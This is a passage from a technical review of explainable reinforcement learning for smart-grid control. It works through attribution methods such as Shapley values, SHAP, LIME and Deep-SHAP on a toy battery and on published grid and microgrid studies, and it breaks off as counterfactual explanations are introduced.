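# Explainable reinforcement learning for control decisions in smart grids: methods and what they can and cannot justify to operators

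## Learned grid controllers and what operators need explained

A smart grid is an electricity network that uses sensors, communication links and software to help match supply to demand and keep equipment within its limits. Reinforcement learning trains software to make a series of decisions by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Researchers have used it to train controllers that reroute power through a transmission grid, hold local voltages steady, cut demand in an emergency or decide when a battery should charge. Most of these controllers are neural networks, and an operator can't tell from a network's numerical weights why it took a particular action.

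Explainable reinforcement learning tries to give the reasons for a learned controller's decisions. These reasons matter in electricity because an operator usually has to accept the controller's advice, reject it, or answer for it later. The operator may work in a control room or manage a building or a microgrid (a small local network that can run on its own). AI4REALNET (2026), a European research project on AI for critical infrastructure, assumes that humans remain accountable even as they rely on software for faster recommendations.

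### One turn of the control loop

One example is a controller for a transmission grid, the high-voltage network that carries power over long distances. Every five minutes it receives a state, a list of numbers giving the output of each generator, the demand at each connection point and the flow on each line. The policy, the rule that maps states to actions, then picks an action such as reconnecting a line. A simulator computes the grid's state five minutes later and returns a reward, a number that scores the result. During training, an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights over many of these steps to increase the total reward.

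Everything the designer wants has to go into that one number. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, a benchmark they built with staff of the French, German and British grid companies RTE, 50Hertz and National Grid ESO, use the sum

R = α·R_survive + β·R_overload + η·R_cost.

The survival term adds a constant for each step the grid stays up. The overload term rises with spare capacity on the lines and falls with overloads and disconnections. The cost term penalizes energy losses and changes to the generators' schedules. Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini set the weights α, β and η at 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5 in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*.

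Training seeks to maximize the expected discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.99 and five-minute steps, a reward an hour away has about 89% of the weight of an immediate one, and a reward a day away has less than 6%. The Q-value of an action is the controller's estimate of the expected discounted return from taking that action in the current state and following its policy afterwards.

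Three training algorithms recur in the energy literature. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a network to estimate the Q-value of every available action, and the controller takes the action with the highest estimate. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains the policy directly, as a set of probabilities over actions, and limits how much each update can change it. A2C (advantage actor-critic) trains a policy alongside a second network that estimates how good the current state is, and makes actions more likely if they turn out better than that estimate.

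The choice of algorithm affects what information is available to explain a decision. A DQN controller has a score, or Q-value, for each action it rejected, while a PPO policy by itself gives only probabilities. Q-values alone don't explain the choice, because each combines survival, spare capacity and money over the coming hours. If one action has a Q-value of 0.84 and another 0.81, the operator cannot tell which of these factors made the difference.

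### Four control tasks

**Transmission topology switching.** Operators cannot send power from a chosen plant to a chosen town, because flows follow the physics of the network, but they can redistribute the flows by changing the connections. They can open or close a line, or split a substation so that some of the lines, generators and loads that meet there connect to one busbar and the rest to another. The controller's main input is line loading, the flow on a line divided by its thermal limit. Above 1.0 the conductor overheats and sags, and if the overload lasts, protection equipment disconnects the line, which pushes its flow onto neighbouring lines. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) point out in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* that switching costs almost nothing, whereas redispatch (paying generators to change their output) is expensive. Real transmission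 grids must also satisfy N-1 security, which means staying within limits after the loss of any single element.

**Distribution voltage control.** On the lower-voltage networks that supply streets and villages, rooftop solar raises voltage at noon and evening demand lowers it. A voltage controller receives voltage and power readings along a feeder, a line running out from a local substation. It can change transformer settings, switch capacitors or adjust the reactive power of solar inverters, which shifts voltage without delivering net energy.

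**Emergency load shedding.** After a serious fault, voltage or frequency may fall too fast for generators to restore it. The controller receives voltage and frequency measurements over a few seconds and chooses how much demand to disconnect, and where. The grid may collapse if it disconnects too little, but disconnecting more than needed leaves people without power unnecessarily.

**Battery, microgrid and building management.** Butt and Schäfer (2024), in *Why Reinforcement Learning in Energy Systems Needs Explanations*, describe a typical case, a building with rooftop solar panels and a battery. The controller's inputs are the building's demand, the solar output, the energy in the battery and the price of grid electricity. The battery or the grid must cover the net demand, which is demand minus solar output. The controller charges or discharges the battery to minimize the electricity bill.

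### The simulator behind much of the evidence

Research on learned topology control relies heavily on Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from RTE, and on the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions, which RTE launched in 2019. A controller has to keep a simulated grid running for days or weeks in five-minute steps. Van der Sar and colleagues trace the task's growth from 14 substations in 2019 to 36 and 118 in 2020, when the competition added an "opponent" that disconnects lines without warning. The 2021 edition also scored controllers on the alarms they sent to the operator, and the 2022 and 2023 editions had a generation mix with far more wind and solar. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) extended the test bed to several controllers acting at once.

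Results vary widely with the method. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) measured how many of 8,064 steps (four weeks) each controller survived on the 14-substation grid. Doing nothing lasted 847 steps on average, while a plain DQN lasted only 89. PPO with switching actions reached 3,250, and a heavily tuned PPO with hand-written helper rules reached 7,403. A controller that also searches ahead through simulated futures reached 7,937, or 98% of the steps.

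That last figure does not mean the grid was 98% secure. The survey by Van der Sar and colleagues classes the competition rules as N-0, meaning that the grid need not be able to withstand the next failure, and regards the opponent as a push towards more secure behaviour. But *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero, 2025) states that Grid2Op ends an episode when the controller violates N-1. The survey's reading fits better with the 2026 challenge rules described in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026), which end an episode early on events such as a power flow without a solution or an impossible generator schedule. A surviving controller has coped with the disconnections that occurred, but might not have coped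 with others.

The successful entries are also rarely a neural network alone. Since 2019 the standard design has used the learned part only after some line passes a loading threshold, and many entries then simulate a shortlist of actions before choosing one. In the design that won both tracks of the late-2020 competition, a network proposed candidate actions and a risk function based on line loads selected one. In 2026, Krame Kadurha and colleagues finished among the top five without a learned decision rule, completing 189 of 208 final test scenarios. They had tried learned components at three points in earlier versions and found no detectable gain, a result they limit to the models they tested. Anyone explaining "the controller" therefore has to decide whether that means the network or the whole decision process.

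### From simulation to use

*Network Topology Optimisation*, a survey by Britain's electricity system operator, NESO, counted 13 transmission companies with partly developed and operational topology tools. Only a handful were implementing machine learning, all at an early stage. According to the survey, current tools are used in test environments or for limited support in control rooms. The drawbacks it lists for learned methods include limited interpretability, fragility when the network changes and the continuing need for a human in the loop.

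The German project *InnOpTEM* is developing multi-agent reinforcement learning as one of four approaches to congestion, and its team sees all four mainly as decision support for now. A session at the September 2026 summit of LF Energy, an open-source software foundation, covered learned agents that propose switching after a fault (LF Energy, 2026). Those agents were trained on SimBench, a public test network.

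Steiner, in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, describes a tool at Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission company, that has activated balancing power automatically since 2025. He calls it AI but doesn't say that it uses reinforcement learning, so it cannot count as an example of a learned policy controlling a grid. Control-room staff doubted the prototype and hardly used it, partly because it took so much time. He attributes the turnaround to a series of frank discussions, a team of interns who ran the tool, and a joint decision to try it, and mentions no explanations of individual decisions.

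NESO counted only topology tools, so its figures don't measure field use for the other three tasks. In 2024, Butt and Schäfer described emergency voltage and frequency control by a learned agent as a possibility, and their own building controller as a plan. Trials are easier to arrange in a building than on a transmission grid because a bad decision in a building wastes money or makes occupants uncomfortable but does not black out a region.

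### Why grid decisions resist explanation

A good switching action may take hours to show its benefit, or may prevent a failure that then never appears in any record. To rank candidate actions, Krame Kadurha and colleagues trained classifiers to predict survival 40 to 200 steps ahead, or roughly 3 to 17 hours. The classifiers scored between 0.57 and 0.61, where random ranking scores 0.5. If trained models can rank actions by their later effects only slightly better than chance, a one-line explanation to an operator that relies on those effects deserves some suspicion.

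Grid measurements are also physically linked. When one line opens, the flows on others change at the same moment, and generation has to match demand plus losses. An explainer that changes one reading and holds the rest fixed may therefore be testing the policy on a grid state that cannot exist. Overlap between readings also makes it harder to tell which of them influenced a decision. Zetto and colleagues found that a controller given only line loadings learned faster and more steadily than one given every available measurement, with a similar peak score, which suggests that much of the remaining information was redundant for the task.

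Emergencies are rare in the data. In the 2026 challenge, surprise outages in each region come nominally 32 hours apart, or one every 384 steps, and on a calm step the right action is often to do nothing. An explanation method can therefore look accurate on average while failing on the few steps an operator will ask about.

Then there is the number of alternatives. For a substation with two busbars, Marchesini and colleagues give the number of possible reconfigurations as

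N = 2^(lines + generators + loads − 1) − 2^(generators + loads) − 1.

A substation with four lines, two generators and one load has 64 − 8 − 1 = 55 possible switching actions. A single large substation in a bigger grid can have more than 65,000. Designers shorten this list before training starts. *RL2Grid* does so by ranking sampled actions by how long the grid survives after each one. So when an operator asks why the controller did not make a different switch, the reason may be that the switch was never on the list.

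### Kinds of explanation, and faithfulness

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of steps or the whole policy. A local explanation concerns one decision, for example why the controller split a certain substation at 14:05. A global explanation concerns behaviour over many situations, for example that the controller prefers switching to redispatch. Explanations also differ in when they arise. A post-hoc explanation comes from further computation on a trained controller that was not designed to be readable. With a readable controller, such as a short list of if-then rules, the policy itself is the explanation.

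Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually determines the controller's output. Suppose a controller opens a line and the screen gives an overload on line 12 as the reason. Line 12 may really be overloaded, and an experienced operator may accept the explanation. But if the policy would have opened the same line regardless of the loading on line 12, the explanation is unfaithful, however sensible it sounds. Post-hoc methods always carry this risk because the explanation is separate from the policy. In a controller where a network shortlists actions and a simulator picks one, even a perfectly faithful explanation of the network omits how the simulator made the final choice.

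### Three claims, and who needs them

People use explanations to support three different claims:

- **Description:** the explanation gives a correct account of how the policy reached its output.
- **Acceptability:** this action is acceptable now, on this grid, given everything the operator knows.
- **Safety:** the controller is safe across the whole range of conditions it will meet.

None of them follows from another, as a component of Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller illustrates. Their benchmark cancels a surprise attack in a region if one of the attackable lines there is already out of service. The controller therefore opens one chosen line per region whenever loading is low enough, and keeps it open. Over 764 local runs, the opponent carried out 62 attacks with this rule and 2,378 without it, while the controller completed 706 scenarios with the rule and 679 without it.

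The rule is fully described by a few lines of published pseudocode, but that doesn't make the controller's actions acceptable. It disconnects the lines based on the loading threshold alone, without simulating the result, and the team states that it may do so when the removal is unsafe. The case for its safety is even weaker, because a storm or an attacker could take out a different line when the spare path that would have carried the flow is already disconnected. Someone who fully understood the rule would therefore have good reason not to use it on a real grid.

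Control-room operators mostly need to know whether a proposed action is acceptable, and they need to know within minutes. The most direct evidence on what makes an action acceptable comes from Westerbeck (2026), *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*. Westerbeck and colleagues showed operators proposed topologies and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" The constraints they drew from the answers concerned new congestion elsewhere, the number of switching actions, voltage angles and magnitudes, and coordination with neighbouring grids. These are all facts about the grid after the action. Explaining which inputs influenced the neural network would not have settled any of them, though it might show an operator that the advice resulted from a faulty sensor.

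Engineers who build and repair the controller most need a correct description of how it works, since an unfaithful explanation leads them to look for the wrong fault. Approvers, who decide whether the controller may run at all and may have legal duties, need evidence that it is safe, and explanations of a few decisions cannot cover untested conditions. A building manager needs to know whether the controller's effects on bills, comfort and reserve are acceptable, and roughly how it behaves in general, because no one will check it every five minutes.

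Butt and Schäfer make a similar general case for explanation, arguing that the opacity of learned models is a main reason energy companies hold back from using them. They say experts want to know which inputs mattered, while laypeople want causes they can act on. The subject is new. They count 4 publications on explainable AI and energy systems in 2010–2019 and 64 in 2020–2023, few of which concern reinforcement learning. Their position paper reports no test of whether explanations increase people's trust in a controller or make that trust more accurate.

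One of their two leading examples, emergency voltage and frequency control, also has conflicting requirements. They want learned agents there because humans react too slowly, but they also want explanations to convince operators and help investigators trace any damage. Operators who can't act in time also don't have time to read an explanation first. In load shedding, the explanation can help the investigation afterwards, but the decision to trust the controller has to be made before the emergency, based on other evidence.

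### A battery small enough to check by hand

A toy controller makes it possible to compare explanation methods against a known answer. It runs a battery and has three inputs, each 0 or 1. Input x1 is 1 if the battery holds charge, x2 is 1 if the electricity price is high now, and x3 is 1 if the price will be high in the next hour. The policy is

discharge in kW = x1·x2·(10 − 6·x3).

The battery discharges at 10 kW when it is charged, the price is high now and the price will be low later, a state written (1,1,0). If the price will stay high, (1,1,1), it discharges at 4 kW and keeps some energy. It does nothing in the other six states. The decision to be explained is the 10 kW discharge at (1,1,0).

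Anyone can verify a description here, because the formula is the whole policy. The 10 kW may still be unacceptable, for example if the local feeder is already close to its upper voltage limit or the manager wants a full battery before a forecast storm. The formula has no input for either. A safety check could test all eight combinations of inputs, which would be infeasible for a grid with 118 substations, but it still would not account for the feeder's voltage.

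The formula multiplies its three inputs, so each one affects the discharge only when the other two are 1. For example, charge has no effect while the price is low, and a high price has no effect when the battery is empty. Any method that divides the 10 kW among the inputs therefore needs a rule for splitting a joint effect.

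## Which measurements influenced a decision

Feature attribution scores each input by how much it contributed to a decision, relative to a stated reference. The usual rule for splitting a joint effect, such as the toy battery's 10 kW discharge, comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among players whose contributions depend on who else is playing.

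### The Shapley value, worked on the battery

If we know none of the three inputs and all eight states are equally likely, the expected discharge is (10 + 4)/8 = 1.75 kW. We then learn the true inputs one at a time. Learning first that the battery holds charge raises the expected discharge to 3.5 kW. Learning next that the price is high now raises it to 7 kW, and then learning that the price will be low later raises it to 10 kW.

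In that order, the current price adds 3.5 kW, but it would add 5 kW if it came last. Shapley's rule removes this dependence on order by averaging over all orders.

| Order of revealing | Charge | Price now | Price later |
|---|---|---|---|
| charge, now, later | 1.75 | 3.5 | 3 |
| charge, later, now | 1.75 | 5 | 1.5 |
| now, charge, later | 3.5 | 1.75 | 3 |
| now, later, charge | 5 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
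| later, charge, now | 2.5 | 5 | 0.75 |
| later, now, charge | 5 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| **Average (kW)** | **3.25** | **3.25** | **1.75** |

Each row adds up to 8.25 kW because every order starts at 1.75 and ends at 10, so the averages also add up to 8.25. The scores therefore account for the whole gap between the actual output and the reference average, which is called the efficiency property.

For a policy with n inputs, let v(C) be the expected output when only the inputs in the set C are known. The Shapley value of input i is

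φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ],

where the sum runs over every set C that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in C come before i, and the second is what i adds at that point.

Beechey and Şimşek (2025) point out in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* that the Shapley rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms. One is efficiency. The others require that inputs with interchangeable effects get equal scores, that any input that never changes v gets zero, and that the scores for a sum of two outputs equal the sum of the separate scores. The axioms specify how to divide v fairly but not how to calculate it, and most of the practical problems start with that calculation.

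### Compared with what?

The expected discharge of 1.75 kW assumes that all eight states are equally likely. If an analyst instead collects reference states only from high-price hours, the expected discharge with nothing else known becomes 3.5 kW, and the scores become 4.25 kW for charge, 0 for the current price and 2.25 kW for the later price. These add up to 6.5 kW, as efficiency requires, but the current price scores 0 even though a low price would stop the discharge completely.

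Both sets of scores are correct. One compares the decision with an ordinary hour, and the other compares it with similarly expensive hours, where a high price is normal and so scores zero. An operator who sees the zero without knowing the reference will probably conclude that the controller ignores the price.

The scores can miss a faulty sensor in the same way. If a voltage reading has been stuck at one value for a month and the reference states come from that month, the reading scores zero no matter how much the policy relies on it.

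### KernelSHAP, Deep-SHAP, gradients and LIME

An exact calculation requires v(C) for all 2ⁿ sets of inputs, which is 8 sets for the toy battery, about a billion for a controller with 30 inputs and more than 10¹⁰⁶ for one with 354. Each v(C) is also an average over many states. The methods in everyday use therefore estimate the Shapley value or replace it with something that takes less computation.

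KernelSHAP treats the policy as a black box. It samples sets of inputs and estimates v(C) for each one by filling in the missing inputs from reference states. It then fits one score per input, so that the scores of the inputs in C add up as closely as possible to v(C) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty set. Each set gets a weight proportional to

(n − 1) / [ (number of sets of size |C|) · |C| · (n − |C|) ],

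which favours very small and very large sets. With these weights, and the condition that the scores sum to the full gap, the best fit over all sets is exactly the Shapley value.

On the toy battery, the fit again gives 3.25, 3.25 and 1.75, but it isn't close, because scores that add up can only approximate a policy that multiplies its inputs. The scores for charge and current price total 6.5 kW, while knowing only those two measurements raises the expected discharge by 5.25 kW. The scores overshoot for all six partial sets of measurements, by between 1 and 1.75 kW.

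Gradient sensitivity needs much less computation, only a single backward pass through the network. It computes the slope of the output with respect to each input at the present state, so it describes only the effect of tiny changes. In the state (0,0,0), with an empty battery and a low price, changing any one input leaves the discharge at zero. All three slopes are therefore zero too, and the gradients do not explain why the battery isn't discharging. The same happens once a limit has capped the output.

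Deep-SHAP also works backwards through the network. It compares each unit's activity in the current state with its activity in a reference state, passes the differences back layer by layer, and averages the results over several reference states. This approximates Shapley values quickly, but it requires access to the network's internals.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes random variations on the present state, runs the policy on each, and fits a linear model to the results. The slopes of that model are the explanation. The fit gives more weight to variations closer to the present state, using the formula exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the present state and σ, which the user has to choose, sets the width of the neighbourhood.

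The table shows these methods applied to the same 10 kW decision. The gradients are calculated as if the inputs could take any value between 0 and 1.

| Method | Charge | Price now | Price later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, all eight states as reference | 3.25 | 3.25 | 1.75 |
| Shapley, high-price hours as reference | 4.25 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Gradient | 10 | 10 | −6 |
| Gradient × difference from the average input | 5 | 5 | 3 |
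| LIME slopes, very narrow neighbourhood | 10 | 10 | −6 |
| LIME slopes, very wide neighbourhood | 3.5 | 3.5 | −1.5 |

A slope of −6 means that a higher price later would reduce the discharge, so the low forecast price supports discharging, and the minus signs are not a disagreement. The sizes are a bigger problem. LIME's slope for the current price falls from 10 to 3.5 when only σ changes. Multiplying each gradient by the input's difference from its average gives scores that total 13 kW, although only 8.25 kW needs explaining.

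### Deep-SHAP on transmission grids

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues were early to apply Deep-SHAP to grid control. Their 2022 paper, *Explainable AI in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Emergency Control*, applies it to an emergency controller, and three of them had published a paper on the same idea in 2020. Butt and Schäfer say a deep explainer for emergency control provides "at least initial interpretations", but they judge that explainability in such systems is still mostly missing.

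A later study, *Data-driven active corrective control in power systems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), trained a variant of DQN to relieve overloads on a 36-substation grid in Grid2Op. Most of the team worked for the State Grid company in China's Hubei province. The controller receives 354 readings and picks one of 153 actions. One action does nothing, and each of the others raises one generator's output and lowers another's by the same amount.

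Li and colleagues explained two test decisions. In the first, a fault had overloaded line 25, which ranked highest, followed by line 24, at 90% of its limit. In the second, the high scores went to an overloaded line 13, line 11 at 97% of its limit, a generator at its 400 MW maximum, and another generator on standby. They find this pattern reasonable because the reward penalizes overloads.

Their main result is that Deep-SHAP took 23 seconds and ordinary SHAP took 11,592, a 504-fold difference. But Deep-SHAP also had less to compute. The ordinary SHAP run used an initial set of samples drawn from 300 scenarios and covered all 153 actions, while the Deep-SHAP run used 50 samples and covered only the chosen action. If the initial set held 300 samples and running time grew in proportion to the number of samples and the number of actions, those cuts alone would reduce the running time by a factor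 of 918. The comparison therefore can't show how much the backward pass contributed to the speedup.

The smaller sample also changed the reference. The team discarded most of the normal states to concentrate on faults, which are rare in grid data, so the share of fault states rose from 12% to 72%. This has the same effect as collecting only high-price hours for the battery. When most of the reference states involve a fault, a heavily loaded line is less unusual and tends to get a lower score.

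To check accuracy, the team compared Deep-SHAP with ordinary SHAP on 100 randomly chosen samples. On average, Deep-SHAP's top five inputs included 82.4% of ordinary SHAP's top five, with a range from 40% to 100%. The average overlap was 80.5% for the top ten and 80.3% for the top twenty. An operator reading a five-line explanation would usually see four of the same inputs, but sometimes only two. The comparison changed both the method and the reference set, so it can't show which caused the mismatches. Agreement with ordinary SHAP also doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful, because ordinary SHAP is itself an estimate that depends on its reference set.

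### Action, return or predicted value

The toy battery has one output, but a reinforcement learning controller has several things that can be explained. Beechey and Şimşek build on SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), an earlier framework that separates three targets of explanation, each with its own version of v(C).

- **Behaviour** is the probability of choosing a given action. Here v(C) is the average probability over the states the policy visits in which the inputs in C have their present values.
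- **Outcome** is the expected return. Here v(C) is the return the controller would get if it had to choose its action in this one state from the inputs in C alone, and then went back to its normal policy.
- **Prediction** is the controller's own estimate of the return. Here v(C) is the average of that estimate over the matching states.

The same reading can get very different scores for behaviour, outcome and prediction. Suppose switching at either of two substations would work equally well, and a small voltage difference determines which one the agent chooses. That voltage gets a large behaviour score but an outcome score close to zero. High demand across the whole grid may get a large prediction score but little behaviour score, because it makes every action look worse without favouring any of them.

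This distinction affects how to read the 36-substation study. Its network calculates each Q-value as Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a), where V rates the situation and is the same for all 153 actions, while A rates the particular action. By the axiom on sums, the Shapley scores for Q are the scores for V plus the scores for A. If an overloaded line lowers V by 0.3, it will therefore rank high in the explanation of whichever action is chosen, even if it played no part in the choice. This may partly explain why overloads top the study's rankings. Explaining A alone, or the difference between two actions' Q-values, would remove V's contribution.

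A similar confusion appears in *Explainable deep reinforcement learning for resilient and battery-aware microgrid control* (Nejati Amiri and Guéniat, 2026), which studies a village microgrid in a cyclone-prone part of Andhra Pradesh, India. The paper applies KernelSHAP to both the actor, which chooses the PPO controller's actions, and the critic, which predicts the return. Battery charge, business demand and renewable generation scored highest for the critic, and the paper describes them as dominant in shaping the agent's decisions. But PPO uses the critic only during training. The critic's scores show which measurements raised or lowered its predicted return, and only the actor's scores concern the decisions.

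Exact calculation is infeasible for all three targets, so Beechey and Şimşek's FastSVERL trains networks to estimate them. One network learns v(C) by predicting the policy's output from states with some inputs masked. Since it can't recover the exact output from partial information, it learns the average, which is v(C). A second network learns to produce the scores for any state and action directly, using KernelSHAP's weighted fit. After training, an explanation takes one pass through the network instead of a new round of sampling, and the estimator can keep learning as the policy changes.

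The outcome target is harder to compute because it would require the return for every combination of state and input set. FastSVERL instead trains a single value network that takes the state and the set as extra inputs.

Beechey and Şimşek prove that a sufficiently flexible network, trained to its optimum, gives exact Shapley values for behaviour in every state the policy visits. But the states a grid operator will ask about are among the least visited, so the estimator has the fewest examples of the states where accuracy matters most. The method also spreads any gap between the sum of the estimated scores and the required total equally over the inputs, so the usual sum check won't reveal errors in individual scores.

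### Inputs that cannot change alone

Grid readings are physically linked, so an explainer that changes one reading alone can give the policy an impossible state. The policy still produces an output, but it was never trained on such states, so that output can be arbitrary.

How often this happens depends on whether v(C) is defined marginally or conditionally. The marginal version, used by standard KernelSHAP, keeps the known inputs fixed and draws the missing ones from the reference set, even if they don't fit the known ones. The conditional version, used by SVERL, averages only over states in which the known inputs have their present values. When the inputs are independent, as in the toy battery so far, both versions give the same result.

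The marginal and conditional versions give different scores if the battery has a second charge sensor that always matches the first and that the policy never reads. The marginal version gives the new sensor zero and leaves the other scores unchanged. The conditional version gives about 1.35 kW to each sensor, 3.60 kW to the current price and 1.94 kW to the later price. The new sensor gets a score even though the policy ignores it, because knowing its reading makes the discharge easier to predict.

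The marginal version has the opposite weakness, because its scores can depend on inputs that never occur. For example, a network might follow the battery formula when the sensors agree but output 20 kW when they differ. It behaves the same as a network that always follows the formula in every hour that can occur, but its marginal scores are different because the explainer also tests it on sensor readings that disagree.

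Marginal scores are better for an engineer who wants to know which inputs the policy uses. Conditional scores avoid impossible states, but they need enough recorded states that match the readings being held fixed. With dozens of continuous readings, almost none match exactly, so conditional scores need a trained estimator such as FastSVERL's. A third option is to change a physical cause instead of a reading. For example, the engineer can raise demand at one substation by 10 MW, solve the power flow again and give the policy the complete new state. The result shows how demand affects the policy's decision when every sensor responds as it would in reality.

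The controller for the Indian microgrid receives six quantities for each of the last five hours, or 30 inputs in all. The quantities are battery charge, essential demand, business demand, agricultural demand, renewable generation and net energy. Net energy is renewable generation minus the three demands, so five of the 30 inputs can be calculated exactly from the others.

Nejati Amiri and Guéniat computed scores over 5,000 states and found that high business demand counted against discharging the battery. They suggest that the controller was saving energy for higher-priority loads, which is possible, but the scores can't establish it. The explainer can raise business demand without changing net energy, whereas in a real village the extra demand lowers net energy by the same amount. Suppose a controller sets its discharge at −0.2 × business demand − 0.5 × net energy. A 10 kW rise in business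 demand changes the discharge by −2 kW through the first term and +5 kW through the second, so the battery discharges 3 kW more even though the slope for business demand is negative.

Battery readings from nearby hours are also similar. The converter is rated at 52 kW and the battery stores 780 kWh, so the charge can change by only about 7% of capacity in an hour, and on average it changed by 1.6%. High charge now and two or three hours ago raised the critic's scores, while high charge four hours ago lowered them. The paper suggests that this may be because the battery was under-used. Alternatively, the network may just be tracking whether the battery is filling up, by adding recent readings and subtracting an older one.

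### Three hours in a cyclone

An earlier study of the same microgrid shows a different gap between the explanation and the decision. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Local Interpretability for Transparent Microgrid Resilience Energy Management*, Nejati Amiri, Annaz and colleagues (2025) trained a PPO controller on weather from Cyclone Laila, which struck in May 2010. The controller scored 0.9736 on a resilience index that weights essential demand seven times as heavily as agricultural demand and equals 1 when no demand goes unmet. They then used LIME on three hours of one day, one each for idling, charging and discharging.

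In the idle hour, battery charge, renewable generation and net energy pushed the controller towards discharging, while business demand pushed against it almost as strongly. Nejati Amiri and colleagues conclude that this balance led the controller to stay idle. But their simulator also has a fixed rule that blocks discharging whenever net energy is zero or positive, and blocks charging whenever it is negative. LIME explains the actor's output before this rule applies. In some hours the rule alone may determine what the battery does, and an explanation of the network will not show this.

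During training, renewable generation and demand followed one fixed historical record, and only the battery's starting charge varied between runs. Most of the variations LIME generates for a given hour therefore combine weather and demand in ways that did not occur in training. LIME's slopes describe how the network extrapolates to these cases and may reveal little about what it learned.

Three hours are also too few to rank the inputs in general. The paper's summary lists renewable generation as the most influential input, but in the detailed results business demand ranks first in the idle hour, and battery charge ranks first among the factors favouring charging.

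### Tests of faithfulness

These studies usually evaluate the scores by whether they match what an engineer would expect, and the scores do point to overloaded lines or surplus solar power. Several tests can show whether the scores also reflect what influenced the policy's decisions.

A deletion test replaces the highest-scoring inputs with reference values, runs the policy again and measures how much the output changes. Replacing randomly chosen inputs should change it less. On the toy battery, with all eight states as reference, replacing either the charge or the current price lowers the discharge by 5 kW on average, and replacing the later price lowers it by 3 kW, which matches the Shapley ranking. Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology rejected SHAP for a building controller and used a feature-removal test.

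But deletion tests share the weaknesses of the scores they check. If the reference contains only high-price hours, replacing the current price changes nothing, so the misleading score of zero passes the test. Replacing one reading can also create another impossible grid state. And if a policy can get the same information from two readings, removing one may have little effect even when the information is essential.

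A randomized-weights test replaces the trained network's weights with random numbers and recomputes the scores. If the ranking barely changes, it reflects the data more than what the controller learned. This test would be useful for the 36-substation study because the formula that Li and colleagues give multiplies a gradient by the input's difference from a reference. An overloaded line differs a lot from its reference, so it could rank near the top with almost any gradient. Only a comparison with an untrained network would show how much of the ranking came from training.

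Repeatability matters most for LIME and KernelSHAP, which rely on random samples. An analyst can rerun the explanation with different samples, or on a state that differs by no more than sensor noise, and count how many of the top inputs stay the same. If the top five change from run to run, an operator shouldn't act on them. Stable scores may still be wrong, since a gradient gives the same answer on every run even when it misses an important input.

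Neither the corrective-control study nor either microgrid study used any of these three tests. Li and colleagues checked agreement with ordinary SHAP. In the 2026 microgrid study, Nejati Amiri and Guéniat compared SHAP scores across the 5,000 states with LIME slopes at three time steps and reported strong alignment, but gave no numerical measure of it. The two methods also differed on some inputs. Current essential demand mattered in LIME's discharging example but was not among the top SHAP inputs, while battery charge scored high under SHAP but rarely appeared under LIME. Even perfect agreement would be limited evidence, because both methods can vary net energy separately from the quantities that determine it. The 2025 microgrid study judged its explanations only by whether they seemed plausible. All three papers claim that explanations support trust, but none of the studies asked an operator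 to use one.

### Whether the action was good

Even a faithful attribution would not show whether the action worked. For the two decisions that Li and colleagues explained, the evidence of success is a pair of plots of line loadings before and after the action. The controller's changes to generation brought every line below 71% of its limit in one case and below 80% in the other. An operator could judge the action from those plots without any attribution scores.

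Both examples were also successes. After the first 750 training scenarios, the controller kept the grid running for more than 230 of the day's 288 steps in 80% of the scenarios, and for between 200 and 230 steps in the other 20%. Scores for the final steps of those shorter runs might have helped an engineer find the fault, but they would have looked as orderly as the published ones.

At one charging step in the microgrid results, the 2026 controller allotted 68% of the available power to business loads and 21% to essential ones. LIME related this split to the demand readings, but no attribution can show whether the split was acceptable. That depends on whether essential users went short, and the simulation recorded no unmet essential demand in either of the main evaluation runs.

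Under uncertain weather, the same learned controller left 37.55 kWh of demand unserved over the evaluation period, compared with 16.18 kWh for a conventional controller that solves an optimization problem at every step. In return, the learned controller extended the battery's expected life by about 5%. The scores for charge, demand and sunshine do not show whether the village would accept that trade-off.

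SVERL's outcome scores come closest to answering the question, because they measure how much each reading improved the expected return. But they compare the controller with a less informed version of itself, not the chosen action with a better one, and they reflect only what the reward includes. If the reward omits the next line failure or a neighbouring grid's limits, the scores can still be high for an action that doesn't account for either.

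## What would have changed the decision, and why not another action

Attribution scores rank the inputs to a decision, but an operator who disagrees with the decision usually has a more specific question, such as what would have had to be different for the controller to act differently. A counterfactual explanation describes a situation, as close as possible to the real one, in which the controller would have done something else. For the toy battery, one counterfactual is "if the price had been low, the battery would not have discharged".

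The operator may also ask why the controller didn't take another action in the same situation. A contrastive explanation answers this by comparing the two actions. *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations* (2022) similarly distinguishes counterfactual explanations, which concern how to alter the past to get a different outcome, from contrastive ones, which concern why one outcome occurred instead of another.

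A counterfactual can help describe the controller because it shows how the policy responds to changes in its inputs. Comparing what each action would lead to is more relevant to judging whether an action is acceptable.

### The nearest state with a different action

Let s be the present state, π the policy and b an action that the policy did not choose. The counterfactual state s′ is the solution to

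minimize d(s, s′) subject to π(s′) = b,

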